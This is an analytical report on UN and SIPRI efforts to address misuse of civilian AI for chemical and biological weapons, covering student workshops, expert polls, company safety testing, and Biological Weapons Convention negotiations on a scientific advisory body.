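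The book opens with a four-page introduction. *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025) runs from page 25 to page 42, and *Responsible innovation for peace and security: a how-to guide* (2025) from page 43 to page 63. The December slides cover these two subjects in the same order, after a first session on identifying risks, so a lecturer could use the slides and the book together.

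In the slides' session on governance, students learn who makes rules for AI and how strong those rules are, from binding law to companies' own promises. They distinguish measures that enable the technology, such as technical standards, from those that limit it, such as export controls. They also discuss how AI is difficult to govern because it is hard to define, institutions move slowly, and the great powers are competing. The session ends with what AI practitioners can contribute, including expertise and advocacy. The slides still cite an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

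The method's main tools for practical work are the mapping techniques and the choice between accepting, mitigating, avoiding and transferring a risk. Lecturers can also use the free materials listed on UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security*, which include a guide to example standards, tools and practices.

Chemical and biological misuse is a small part of the project's public material. When UNODA announced the handbook, it gave disinformation, cyberattacks and terrorist operations as examples of misuse. The text of the December slides mentions deepfakes but not chemical or biological weapons. The subject came up more directly at two events. In May 2024, the project held a public discussion on what the AI community could learn about misuse from the biotechnology industry. That October, at a UN meeting in New York, the EU diplomat Marketa Homolkova spoke of a growing threat of AI misuse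 in areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

It makes sense to teach a general method, because students go on to work on many kinds of system and detailed examples of biological misuse could themselves be dangerous. But a general method works less well in biology and chemistry, because a programmer who can easily see how a camera drone might carry a grenade may have no idea whether a predicted protein is dangerous. The most useful part of UNODA's method is then probably the advice to transfer the problem. To follow it, a student would need to know whom to call, which depends on the country and often on the university.

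### Results and the end of EU funding

UNODA's record of events includes attendance, countries and topics but no results from before-and-after surveys, so it does not show whether students became better at spotting misuse. The Tallinn workshop included live polls, but UNODA does not report the answers.

The organisers could have run a simple test by giving students a short description of a harmless AI project before the workshop and a similar one afterwards, and asking them to list the risks of each. Someone could then have marked the answers without knowing which came first. Asking students a year later whether they had changed a design or delayed a release would be even more informative. The EU may have better evidence than the public, because the Council required UNODA and SIPRI to submit quarterly joint reports as the basis for its own evaluation.

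There is also little evidence that universities have adopted the material. UNODA says that it designed the handbook for use in curricula, but it names no course that uses it in its announcement. The project's web page points students to *We Are AI*, a course from NYU's Center for Responsible AI, but this does not show that anyone teaches the handbook. In November 2025, near the end of the project, Boulanin and colleagues judged that academic efforts to bring responsible AI into teaching "remain limited", and a few dozen workshop graduates could hardly have changed that in two years.

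The project launched in early 2023, and EU support was due to last 36 months from the signing of a funding agreement, until about early 2026. UNODA continued its outreach in the last months. In October 2025, Charles Ovink, the UNODA official who worked on the project, met researchers at Princeton University's programme on science and global security, which has long experience in arms control. The handbook and other materials were still on UNODA's website in June 2026, with an acknowledgement of EU funding. Another series of workshops would need a new grant or a share of UNODA's own budget, because bringing students together from a dozen or more countries is expensive.

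## What UNODA and SIPRI learned from experts and AI companies

UNODA and SIPRI also used their EU project to consult people who build, study and regulate AI. In November 2025, SIPRI published the results in the report by Boulanin and colleagues, who wrote mainly for officials and others working on international AI governance. They surveyed the risks of civilian AI, described what developers were doing about them and recommended changes.

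### The consultations

Between 2022 and 2025, UNODA and SIPRI organised 24 events: seven expert dialogues, two public panels, six closed roundtables with companies, five student workshops and four roundtables with science and engineering faculty. They thank more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations, and also drew on published research.

The first dialogue took place online on 13 and 14 September 2023. According to SIPRI, 15 experts mapped ways people might misuse civilian AI and discussed how aware its developers were of the risks. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023) lists the main issues they raised as structural risks, the convergence of physical, digital and political threats, and the need to educate developers; it does not list chemical or biological weapons among them.

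The experts and company representatives spoke under the Chatham House Rule. This probably made company staff more candid, but readers can't tell whether a view came from one company or all of them. Boulanin and colleagues also describe the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, as an important source. Much of their account of the large companies therefore depends on what those companies chose to tell them or publish.

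### Misuse, accidents and structural risks

Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks by how the harm comes about, using the categories that UNODA also teaches to students. Their examples of misuse are a fake audio recording that spread just before Slovakia's 2023 election, criminals who used Anthropic's Claude model for data theft and extortion, and commercial drones that armed forces have adapted for war. They concede that people have always misused ordinary products, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks favoured by the terrorist group ISIS. But they argue that AI also lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets one attacker do much more and might make new kinds of harm possible. As evidence for new kinds of harm, they cite the 2022 drug-discovery experiment on toxic molecules.

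Accidental risks include technical failures and the side effects of systems that work as intended. Social media companies, for example, built algorithms to show people what they like, and these have also deepened political divisions. Boulanin and colleagues also count the loss of human control over a superintelligent AI as an accidental risk, but note that many AI experts find it highly implausible.

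The structural risks are more varied. AI could shift power between states, make people too dependent on machines, or cause unrest in the countries that supply its minerals and labour. The structural risk most relevant to CBRN weapons is the open release of advanced models. Boulanin and colleagues find it plausible that open release could help malicious groups and foreign armies, but also that restrictions could make some states feel excluded and push them towards destabilising weapons. They do not choose between the two arguments.

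These categories call for different remedies. A company can limit misuse by controlling who gets access, and can reduce accidents by testing for reliability, but no single developer can do much about the balance of power. The categories also overlap. If a university releases a biodesign tool for anyone to download and a terrorist uses it, the release is part of a structural problem and the attack is misuse.

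Boulanin and colleagues regard the likelihood of misuse as beyond dispute and think experts disagree only about how severe it will be. This is fair for deepfakes and cybercrime, which have already happened. But they cite no case in which AI helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and experts disagree in large part about how likely that is.

### The expert poll

During the dialogues, Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate, from 0 to 5, their concern about three kinds of misuse, and nobody chose 0 or 1.

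| Kind of misuse | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as deception and surveillance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 |

The averages are about 4.9 for political misuse, 4.4 for cyberattacks and 3.7 for physical attacks. The experts also voted on which kind of misuse should be the international community's primary concern. Political misuse received 10 votes, cyberattacks 6 and physical attacks 5. The votes total 21, so some experts presumably chose more than one.

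Experts also answered questions about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Nine of 14 called it game-changing for digital threats, meaning it had introduced new ones, and 8 of 15 said the same of political threats. Only 3 of 11 called it game-changing for physical threats. Of the other eight, five thought it mainly expanded existing physical threats and three thought it changed their typical character, for instance by making attacks more effective or harder to trace.

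A poll this small can show only what this group thought, but their view was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12 of them rated political misuse above physical attack. Most also took physical attacks seriously, with 10 of 14 rating them 4 or 5.

The poll is a poor guide to what experts in general believe. The organisers invited the participants instead of choosing them at random, and one person's answer changes a result by about 7 percentage points. Even in a random sample, 3 out of 11 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a tenth to more than half. The poll is undated, but it may have been taken at the first dialogue in September 2023, because the number of answers matches the 15 experts there. If so, the experts answered two years before Anthropic reported the extortion case.

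For CBRN risk, the wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the numbers. The published questions refer to "physical attacks", which could mean an armed drone, a bomb or a pathogen. An expert who was very worried about drones and not at all about pathogens might have given the same answer as one with the opposite view. "Concern" also combines likelihood and severity, so a rating of 3 could mean a moderate danger or a catastrophe that the expert thought very unlikely.

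The question about game-changing effects has a further flaw. Boulanin and colleagues counted AI's expansion of existing threats as "not game-changing", and gave a larger set of capable attackers as an example. This example is also the main fear about chatbots and biological weapons, so an expert who was alarmed about chatbots could have been among the five who chose that answer.

### Why AI researchers and biosecurity experts disagree

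When participants discussed the results, Boulanin and colleagues noticed that people's backgrounds influenced their judgements. AI experts tended to stress what AI newly made possible, while specialists in a particular kind of threat compared AI with earlier technologies and saw less change. Boulanin and colleagues call this familiarity bias and find the same division in the literature on biological weapons.

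UNODA and SIPRI report that AI researchers are typically very worried that models will lower the knowledge barrier to designing, acquiring and using these weapons. Biosecurity experts are more likely to point out that an attacker also needs intent, practical capability and money. States with past biological weapons programmes found the weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. These experts do not think better access to information is enough by itself to change the situation.

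The AI researchers' case is strongest if models can replace some expertise that used to take years to acquire. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because models can help inexperienced people solve problems as well as find facts. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, which is skill acquired through practice and hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They warn that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

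The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, since living organisms are less predictable than chemical reactions. He did it without a modern chatbot, so the case can't show how much difference one would make. A beginner may also be unable to tell when a model's advice is wrong.

Biosecurity experts can also point to how rare attacks have been. Second Thoughts' article *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* lists only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, in which case better chatbots may change little. Or many people may have wanted to but lacked the ability, in which case a tool that gave them the ability would be very dangerous. The number of attacks doesn't show which explanation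 is right, because people who gave up early mostly left no trace.

The two groups may also disagree less than they appear to. Suppose an attacker has to overcome four obstacles (knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and organisation) and has a 1 in 10 chance of overcoming each. Only 1 attacker in 10,000 would succeed. If a chatbot removed the knowledge obstacle, 1 in 1,000 would succeed. The danger would have grown tenfold, as AI researchers fear, and 999 out of 1,000 attackers would still fail, as biosecurity experts expect. Real obstacles are not this independent. For example, a wealthy group could hire a scientist, so it would gain less from a chatbot than a poor group would.

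Better measurements would help but are hard to make. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in a discussion of AI and biology repeatedly said that model testing is slow and lags behind the models' capabilities. Variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge also make rigorous tests harder.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement need not delay action. They reason that experts argue about every major technology, that those in the dialogues all wanted developers to behave responsibly, and that working on one risk does not have to mean neglecting another. This is convincing for cheap precautions, such as thinking about misuse before publishing a model, but less so for expensive ones. A government that believes the AI researchers would spend its money on testing models and restricting access to them, while one that believes the biosecurity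 experts might spend it on guarding materials and finding people with violent intentions. Few governments can afford to do all of this well.

### What the large companies do

Boulanin and colleagues list 12 companies that have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but no Chinese company. All the frameworks treat misuse as a priority.

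Companies mostly test for dangerous capabilities in two ways. One is benchmarking. Specialists write questions and answers, ranging from undergraduate level to public knowledge that mainly experts have, and the company scores the model's replies, often with another AI system. Benchmarks are quick and make models easy to compare, but they are poor at testing depth of knowledge. A model may also do well because it saw the questions during training.

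Companies also red-team their models by questioning them at length and trying to get around the safeguards. Microsoft does this with its own staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside specialists. The work is slow and expensive, and OpenAI found that the experts who tested its GPT-4 model varied in creativity, motivation and skill. Secrecy makes CBRN testing harder, since someone with a security clearance may know what to look for but not be allowed to use that knowledge. The field also lacks shared standards, particularly for CBRN risks.

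Red teams also fail to anticipate some kinds of misuse. OpenAI had expected people to use its early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for malware and misleading political content, but it also had to deal with spam for a dubious medical product and with users acting out racist fantasies. Any list of ways to misuse a model may therefore be incomplete, though these surprises were much less serious than a weapon would be.

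After testing, a company can change the model or restrict its use, the same two kinds of fix that UNODA teaches. It can filter training data and the model's answers, check users' identities, limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious activity and cut off people who break the rules. Filters can slow a model down, and they often block harmless questions that contain a suspicious word, which biology students are more likely to ask than most users.

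Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics told Boulanin and colleagues that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They also admitted that they could not foresee every attempt. Boulanin and colleagues give no figures for how many attempts the companies caught or missed, so the claim is hard to assess. The claim also covers misuse in general, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

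### Secrecy and changing commitments

Boulanin and colleagues found that outsiders can learn the general outline of how companies test whether a model could help with CBRN weapons, but few technical details. At a closed meeting, several company representatives argued that publishing too much about tests and safeguards could help an attacker get around them. They preferred to share details only with other companies and with government bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

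This argument is stronger for biological weapons than for most subjects, because a list of questions a model answered too well could help an attacker. But a company could safely publish how many experts tested the model, what qualifications they had, how long they spent testing and what result would have delayed the release. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

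The companies also lack an agreed limit for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged that it is difficult to decide when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to develop biological weapons. Two companies could get the same test results and reach different decisions while each following its own framework.

Boulanin and colleagues describe the large companies' efforts as inconsistent over time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, competitors including Google and Anthropic reportedly hurried their products to market, and many of OpenAI's safety staff left because they disagreed with how carefully it tested its models. In 2025, the new US administration attacked some safeguards as partisan and harmful to innovation, and companies such as Meta and YouTube loosened some restrictions.

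This is good evidence that commitments can change quickly, but weak evidence about commitments on weapons. Boulanin and colleagues support their point about loosened restrictions with news stories about fact-checking, video moderation and chatbots' conversations with children. A company could relax its rules on political speech and keep its safeguards against biological weapons.

### Smaller firms and universities

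Smaller firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Large American companies can hire biologists and chemists to examine their models, but small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of Europe's AI industry, have few or no staff for this work. At an online roundtable, representatives of these smaller firms asked for simple help, such as checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen customers.

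Boulanin and colleagues do not give the number of firms or describe their products. Many small firms can reasonably ignore CBRN risk. An app that schedules deliveries, for example, won't help anyone make a weapon. The finding is more worrying if it applies to a small company that sells protein design software. A checklist might at least lead such a company to ask who its customers are.

Universities have a different problem. Academics gain little from being careful, because hiring and promotion depend on publications, and a young researcher who delays a paper to consider misuse may lose out to a colleague who doesn't. Large universities often have boards that could advise on misuse or export controls, but researchers usually have to approach them first. Boulanin and colleagues heard that junior researchers often don't, sometimes even when the rules require it. This limits what the student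 workshops could achieve.

### Voluntary measures and binding rules

Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation a collective action problem. Everyone is better off if all companies test their models carefully, but a company that delays a release to do so may lose customers to one that doesn't. They conclude that companies can't solve this problem alone and that governments need to agree on minimum standards.

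Companies were willing to accept some government involvement. According to UNODA, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said at a UN event in October 2024 that companies' cooperation with the American government was a sign that they recognised the need for regulatory limits. In closed roundtables in spring 2025, the largest companies strongly preferred light national rules and doubted that a UN-led process could adapt quickly enough. Academics and campaigners suspected that the companies also wanted to avoid the cost of complying with international rules. Both explanations could be true, and the UN's slow progress on other weapons issues partly supports the companies' doubts.

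The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tested these positions. Companies lobbied against a legal duty to evaluate whether their models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, and EU governments agreed on a voluntary code of practice. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, gives a fuller account. The code directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default, including CBRN risk. By January 2026, most major companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company had joined. Companies can use the code to meet obligations in the AI Act that apply whether or not they sign.

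In their 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues complained that the EU code and a similar one from the G7 group of rich democracies gave little guidance on which risks to put first or how to test for them. The yearbook chapter, which has two of the same authors, instead praises the EU code as clear guidance and a common framework. The complaint about priorities seems too harsh, because the EU code explicitly names CBRN risk. But experts still disagree about what the tests should measure, so the complaint about testing is harder to dismiss.

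### The recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues advise senior academics to follow good practice in their own research, discuss misuse in technical classes and bring students together with lawyers and social scientists. They also suggest that universities consider responsible innovation when deciding on promotions. This is probably the most useful of the academic proposals, because it would change the incentives that discourage careful researchers. It would also be hard to carry out, because judging whether someone was right to delay a paper is much harder than counting papers.

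They mainly ask large companies to be more open about how they assess risks, including how far they rely on outside experts and governments. They also want companies to let vetted independent testers use their models without the normal safety restrictions. These tests would show what a model can do if someone defeats its safeguards, which a test of the public version may not reveal. For CBRN testing, the vetting would have to be strict because the testers could see the model's most dangerous answers. Smaller firms should use existing free guidance and get outside help, while industry bodies should spread good methods and learn from other fields where safety is critical.

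States should support teaching, pay for independent testing and help smaller firms. Public testing bodies could address several of the problems the companies described. A government institute can handle secret information, so a company could show it details that would be dangerous to publish. It could also test a biodesign tool for a small firm that has no biologist. Many states lack the staff or equipment for such testing, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest that international organisations help them share resources.

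These recommendations are milder than the argument leading up to them. Boulanin and colleagues argue that self-governance is insufficient and that governments must ensure minimum standards, but none of their three recommendations to states is to require testing by law. They chose steps that could begin without a new agreement, perhaps because the American government had rejected international oversight of AI two months earlier. The EU had also not intended the project to produce new rules.

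Boulanin and colleagues recommend that international organisations raise awareness, coordinate their work and help governments compare testing methods. They found that no single UN body could deal with all the security risks of civilian AI. Responsibility is also divided within governments, they found, with economic ministries usually promoting responsible AI while foreign or defence ministries handle CBRN weapons. They recommend a leading role for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, in coordinating work on testing. For CBRN risks, it would need help from UNODA and the International Atomic Energy Agency, among others.

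They also want the UN's new scientific panel on AI to keep peace and security permanently on its agenda. The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, as Bruun and colleagues explain. The panel could probably study a chatbot that helps a terrorist, because the chatbot is still a civilian product, but a state's use of the same chatbot in a weapons programme would be a more doubtful case. In their chapter on governance, Boulanin and colleagues raise the more specific idea of a joint working group, possibly coordinated by UNODA, to link discussions of AI under the BWC, the CWC, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the convention on certain conventional weapons. They leave this idea out of their final recommendations, which refer only to better coordination.

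## UNIDIR's work on AI and biological and chemical weapons

UNIDIR works mainly with the diplomats who negotiate and run the weapons treaties, whereas UNODA and SIPRI aimed their project at the people who build AI. UNIDIR tries to help these diplomats follow scientific changes that could affect the treaties. Its recent work on AI and biological weapons consists of briefings, a study of cyberattacks on laboratories and support for a proposed scientific advisory body. It has done much less on AI and chemical weapons.

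### The Science and Technology Watchtower

The EU pays for much of this work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/529* (2025) provides €1,671,615 over three years for the Science and Technology Watchtower. This is slightly less than UNODA received for its project on civilian AI. The Council again cited its strategy on illicit firearms, but this time also cited the EU strategy against weapons of mass destruction and named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the project's subjects.

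UNIDIR's main task is horizon scanning, which means regularly searching for new technical developments at an early stage. For each area of disarmament, it promised a research paper, a large dialogue and up to two online briefings every year, plus up to two compendiums of trends over the life of the project. If chemical and biological weapons count as one area, that means three papers, three dialogues and up to six briefings by about 2028.

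UNIDIR's weapons and technology programmes share the project. Technology staff presented it at the launch in New York on 27 October 2025. Under the EU plan, a UNIDIR researcher who specialises in the weapons concerned manages each network of outside experts. The study of cyberattacks also had one author from each programme. Sharing the work makes sense for AI and biology, because an expert on the BWC may know little about what a protein-design model can do, and an expert on such models is just as likely to know little about the BWC.

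The outside experts help UNIDIR choose subjects and check its drafts. UNIDIR (2026) named Jonathan Forman and Una Jakob as co-chairs of the network on chemical and biological weapons, which it planned to launch in January 2026. UNODA's *UNIDIR launches 'Science and Technology Watchtower' project* reports that Forman, a science adviser at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argued at the project's launch that people who monitor science for governments earn credibility through continuity, trust, clear communication and a geographically mixed membership.

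In its account of the launch, UNIDIR warned that AI tools "democratize access to hazardous designs". It gave no evidence for this, and experts still dispute how much AI helps a novice.

The EU plan also requires UNIDIR's project to avoid interfering with negotiations over new scientific bodies for the treaties and to avoid duplicating the work of existing ones, such as the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, which oversees the CWC. The first requirement affects how far UNIDIR can push for an advisory body under the BWC. The second may help explain why UNIDIR has published so little on chemistry.

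### Briefings for diplomats

UNIDIR runs a series of technical briefs with UNODA's Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Implementation Support Unit. *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the organisers want to use technical trends to develop options for the Working Group, where BWC members are negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty. The sessions took place online and lasted 90 minutes.

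| Date | Subject | Speakers | Anyone from an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Biodesign tools | Cassidy Nelson (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Sana Zakaria (RAND Europe), Geoffrey Otim (SynBio Africa), Yensi Flores Bueso (University College Cork) | No |
| 4 December 2025 | Cyberattacks on biological laboratories | Louison Mazeaud (UNODA) and Andraz Kastelic (UNIDIR), with more to follow | None in the announcement |
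| 5 February 2026 | Frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models | Cecil Abungu (University of Cambridge), Hamza Chaudhry (Future of Life Institute), Friederike Grosse-Holz (EU AI Office), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | No |
| 20–21 August 2026 | A scientific advisory body; practical tools | Experts in science advice, diplomacy, public health, verification and biosecurity | None mentioned |

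UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes the session on biodesign tools. The panel covered what the tools can do, how people might misuse them, how governments were responding and what this meant for the BWC, and the speakers then made recommendations. UNIDIR posted a recording, but its written notice does not list the recommendations. A page of text would probably have been more useful to a small delegation, which may have only one person following the whole treaty.

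The December session, announced in UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025), presented the study of cyberattacks and covered its implications for laboratory rules, verification and national law. Both speakers named in the announcement had co-written the study. Mazeaud had since moved from UNIDIR to UNODA.

The session on frontier AI took place four days before the Working Group met again. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "problem–pathway format", in which speakers matched difficulties for the BWC with practical responses. The organisers were concerned that general-purpose models are beginning to change biological research and may create new difficulties for governing biosecurity under the treaty. The responses included AI rules that become stricter as the risk rises, oversight that anticipates new capabilities, and more international cooperation. The speakers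 also considered how to protect peaceful research, because Article X of the BWC promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes.

These options are broad, and a government acting on them would still have to decide which models to test, what result would be alarming and who should see it. Grosse-Holz probably had the most practical experience of these questions among the speakers, since the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

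The panels had no company speakers. Outside experts have no product to defend, and those on the panels included people who work on African and Chinese perspectives as well as European ones. But companies hold most of the unpublished results of tests on their own models, so diplomats could not ask developers what they had seen their models do.

### Tools for prevention and checking

The August 2026 session on practical tools was more concrete. UNIDIR (2026) describes five tools, which differ a good deal in what they do and how close they are to everyday use.

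The World Health Organization has built a questionnaire that governments and laboratories can use to review their own rules step by step. It produces a risk score and suggested priorities for fixes. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, offers free software that companies can use to check orders for synthetic DNA against lists of risky sequences. This software matters for AI because a biodesign tool produces only a digital file, and most people would have to order DNA to make anything from it. IBBIS has also mapped more than 50 sets of rules on synthetic DNA orders.

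RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades biological AI tools by how dangerous they could be, to identify the worrying ones early without restricting all of them. Under the method that UNODA teaches, developers judge whether a risk is tolerable, but the method sets no threshold. RAND's grades could partly fill this gap. A university group with no biosecurity expert could at least see how RAND had rated similar tools. The grades would still be expert judgements, and RAND would have to revise them often as the tools improved.

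VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, worked with King's College London on a method borrowed from nuclear inspectors. The researchers imagined several secret biological weapons programmes, mapped the stages of each and asked what an outsider might notice at each stage. They then checked whether the declarations that BWC members already exchange would reveal those signs, and found important gaps. The scenarios were hypothetical, so they cannot show how often a real programme would escape notice. They can still help diplomats compare proposals, for example by identifying expensive inspections that would find nothing new.

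The fifth tool uses AI. In the VERIBIO project, two universities in Hamburg are training a model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of the bacteria in an industrial process. A deviation might mean that someone had replaced them with a harmful strain. Inspectors could use such a system without seeing all of a company's trade secrets. The risk of exposing those secrets was one of the obstacles to verification in earlier talks.

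False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 batches a year and one is illegal. A model that catches the illegal batch but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would raise about 100 false alarms. Inspectors could manage this if they had a cheap second test, but the system would soon lose support if every alarm led to one government accusing another. VERIBIO is at an early stage, and UNIDIR gives no error rates for it.

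### The study of cyberattacks on laboratories

In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Mazeaud and Kastelic (2025) examine what could go wrong as biological laboratories come to depend on computers. Cyberbiosecurity has no agreed definition, but they use the word for the methods, procedures and measures that protect biosafety and biosecurity from digital threats. Biosafety concerns accidents, such as an employee or a faulty program putting the genome of a dangerous virus online by mistake, while biosecurity concerns deliberate acts. An intruder may only copy information, which they call a passive threat, or may change how a system works, an active threat. A passive threat can lead to an active one, because an intruder who has studied a system is better prepared to tamper with it.

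Mazeaud and Kastelic describe hypothetical incidents that range from mild to serious. In a mild case, someone feeds false sensor readings to a farm and spoils part of a harvest. In more serious cases, someone interferes with automated production so that a medical product becomes useless or harmful, or disables equipment that prevents an accidental release. The real incidents behind the study are mostly attacks on hospitals and medical researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they cite no cyberattack that released a pathogen or helped anyone make a weapon.

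They make a stronger case that exposure is growing. They cite an estimate of 51 laboratories at the highest biological containment level, with 18 more planned or under way. Some researchers now use cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order remotely. More laboratories are therefore handling dangerous material, and more of their work passes through systems that an outsider might access.

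Few governments seem to have responded. Mazeaud and Kastelic searched a database of national laws that UNIDIR runs with VERTIC, and found some kind of cyberbiosecurity measure in 20 of the 187 states that then belonged to the BWC, or about 11 per cent. The total would be lower if it included only specific measures, such as France's rules on protecting data to prevent the loss or theft of microorganisms and toxins. Argentina was counted for a general cybersecurity committee whose measures "may apply to laboratories or hospitals". The total could also be an undercount if the database is missing some states' rules.

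Mazeaud and Kastelic make modest recommendations: governments should put the subject on the agenda of the BWC Working Group and the UN's cybersecurity talks, agree on what the term covers and exchange good practice. They do not propose a minimum standard, even though some of the national measures they found, such as secure backups and controls on digital access, would be fairly easy to require. A laboratory manager would get more practical help from the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which the two also recommend.

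Mazeaud and Kastelic say little about AI in the study. They mention machine learning as a way to find new medicines but do not examine whether AI could help an intruder. Their findings still matter for AI developers who leave hazardous data out of a model's training as a safeguard. That safeguard is less effective if someone can steal the same data from a poorly defended laboratory and train another model on it.

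UNIDIR published a related report in August 2025 on teaching biosecurity to life scientists. It sets out seven teaching approaches and a roadmap for adding the subject to university courses. UNODA's workshops for AI and robotics students largely missed life science students, but UNIDIR's summary of the report does not mention AI.

### A scientific advisory body for the BWC

The BWC has no equivalent of the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board. In 2022, the BWC's five-yearly Review Conference proposed a mechanism for reviewing science and left the Working Group to design it.

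UNIDIR studied the options in June 2021. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) cites that study as one of two sources for the "hybrid" model that members have since been considering. Under this model, experts from every member state could join a large open body to share information and discuss a topic. A smaller committee would then examine the topic in more depth and report. The model is a compromise, because experts from 190 states could hardly draft a technical report together, and states left out of a small committee might not trust what it wrote.

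The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, tested the model with AI as the topic. It held an online meeting in November 2023 to simulate the open body and narrow the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to act as the small committee. They heard three briefings, held a general discussion and split into two groups to consider how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation under the treaty.

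The participants thought chatbots and biodesign tools were highly relevant to the BWC, and singled out AI-assisted protein design as an immediate concern. They stressed that AI produces information, and that turning a design into a physical substance takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some experts still saw AI as a potential game-changer, while others worried that too much regulation could harm biosecurity or keep poorer countries from useful tools.

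They made no formal recommendations, which were outside the purpose of the exercise, but they suggested a plain guide to AI for the treaty's members, regular reviews of the subject and a temporary group of specialists on protein design.

The trial was a limited success. Scientists from 32 countries informally endorsed a common text on a disputed subject, and the officers who helped run the meeting came from institutions in countries including Iran and the United States. Forman, now co-chair of UNIDIR's network, was science adviser. But the organisers had invited all the participants, who spoke under the Chatham House Rule and had no recommendations to argue over. The trial could not show how a real committee would cope with governments that wanted to choose its members or tone down its findings.

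One finding from Trieste soon became outdated. The participants listed protein-design tools' failure to scale up to more complex systems, such as viruses, as a limitation, though they expected some limits to ease. In August 2026, the chair of the Working Group opened a session by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses never before seen in nature. The speed of this change suggests that a scientific review every five years would be too slow for AI.

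UNIDIR returned to the design of the body on 20 August 2026, with speakers who had experience of similar ones. They discussed the OPCW's board, whose 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Some speakers advised such bodies to record disagreements in their reports. This would be especially useful on AI, because AI researchers and biosecurity experts disagree about how much the technology helps an attacker. Experience with the Secretary-General's science board suggested that diplomats need short briefs and informal conversations as well as reports.

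The speakers agreed that the new body should only give advice. A more ambitious event might have broken UNIDIR's promise to the EU not to interfere in the negotiations. By working with the treaty's support unit and comparing existing bodies, UNIDIR could inform the negotiators without taking a side.

### The state of the treaty talks

Whether the body is created depends on a much wider bargain. In 2025, the Working Group moved from general debate to drafting, but procedural deadlock at the end of the year stopped it from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The annual meeting of BWC members also reached no substantive agreement. Earlier that autumn, the United States had invited other countries to join an American-led initiative to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty.

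The group met again from 9 to 13 February 2026 and from 17 to 21 August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, reports that some delegations refused at the start of the August session to confirm wording they had accepted in informal meetings. The Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody".

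Negotiators then made progress on science. They agreed that the large body would report to members every year and that each Review Conference would receive a compilation of five years' reports. They also settled the rules for temporary expert groups and most of the wording on the small committee. They had already accepted that experts should act as individuals.

They put off the question of when the new arrangements would require consensus, which could determine how useful the science body is. If every finding needed unanimous support, one government could block a warning about a technology its own companies sell, or an assessment that made its laboratories look suspicious.

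By the end of the session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. They were further from a deal than this figure suggests, because all the agreements were provisional until members accepted the whole report. The remaining text also covered some of the oldest disputes over the treaty, such as whether importing countries can challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment. The science body is politically tied to a second mechanism, on international cooperation, and disagreement over sanctions or the rules for donors could cause both to fail. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording on legally binding verification.

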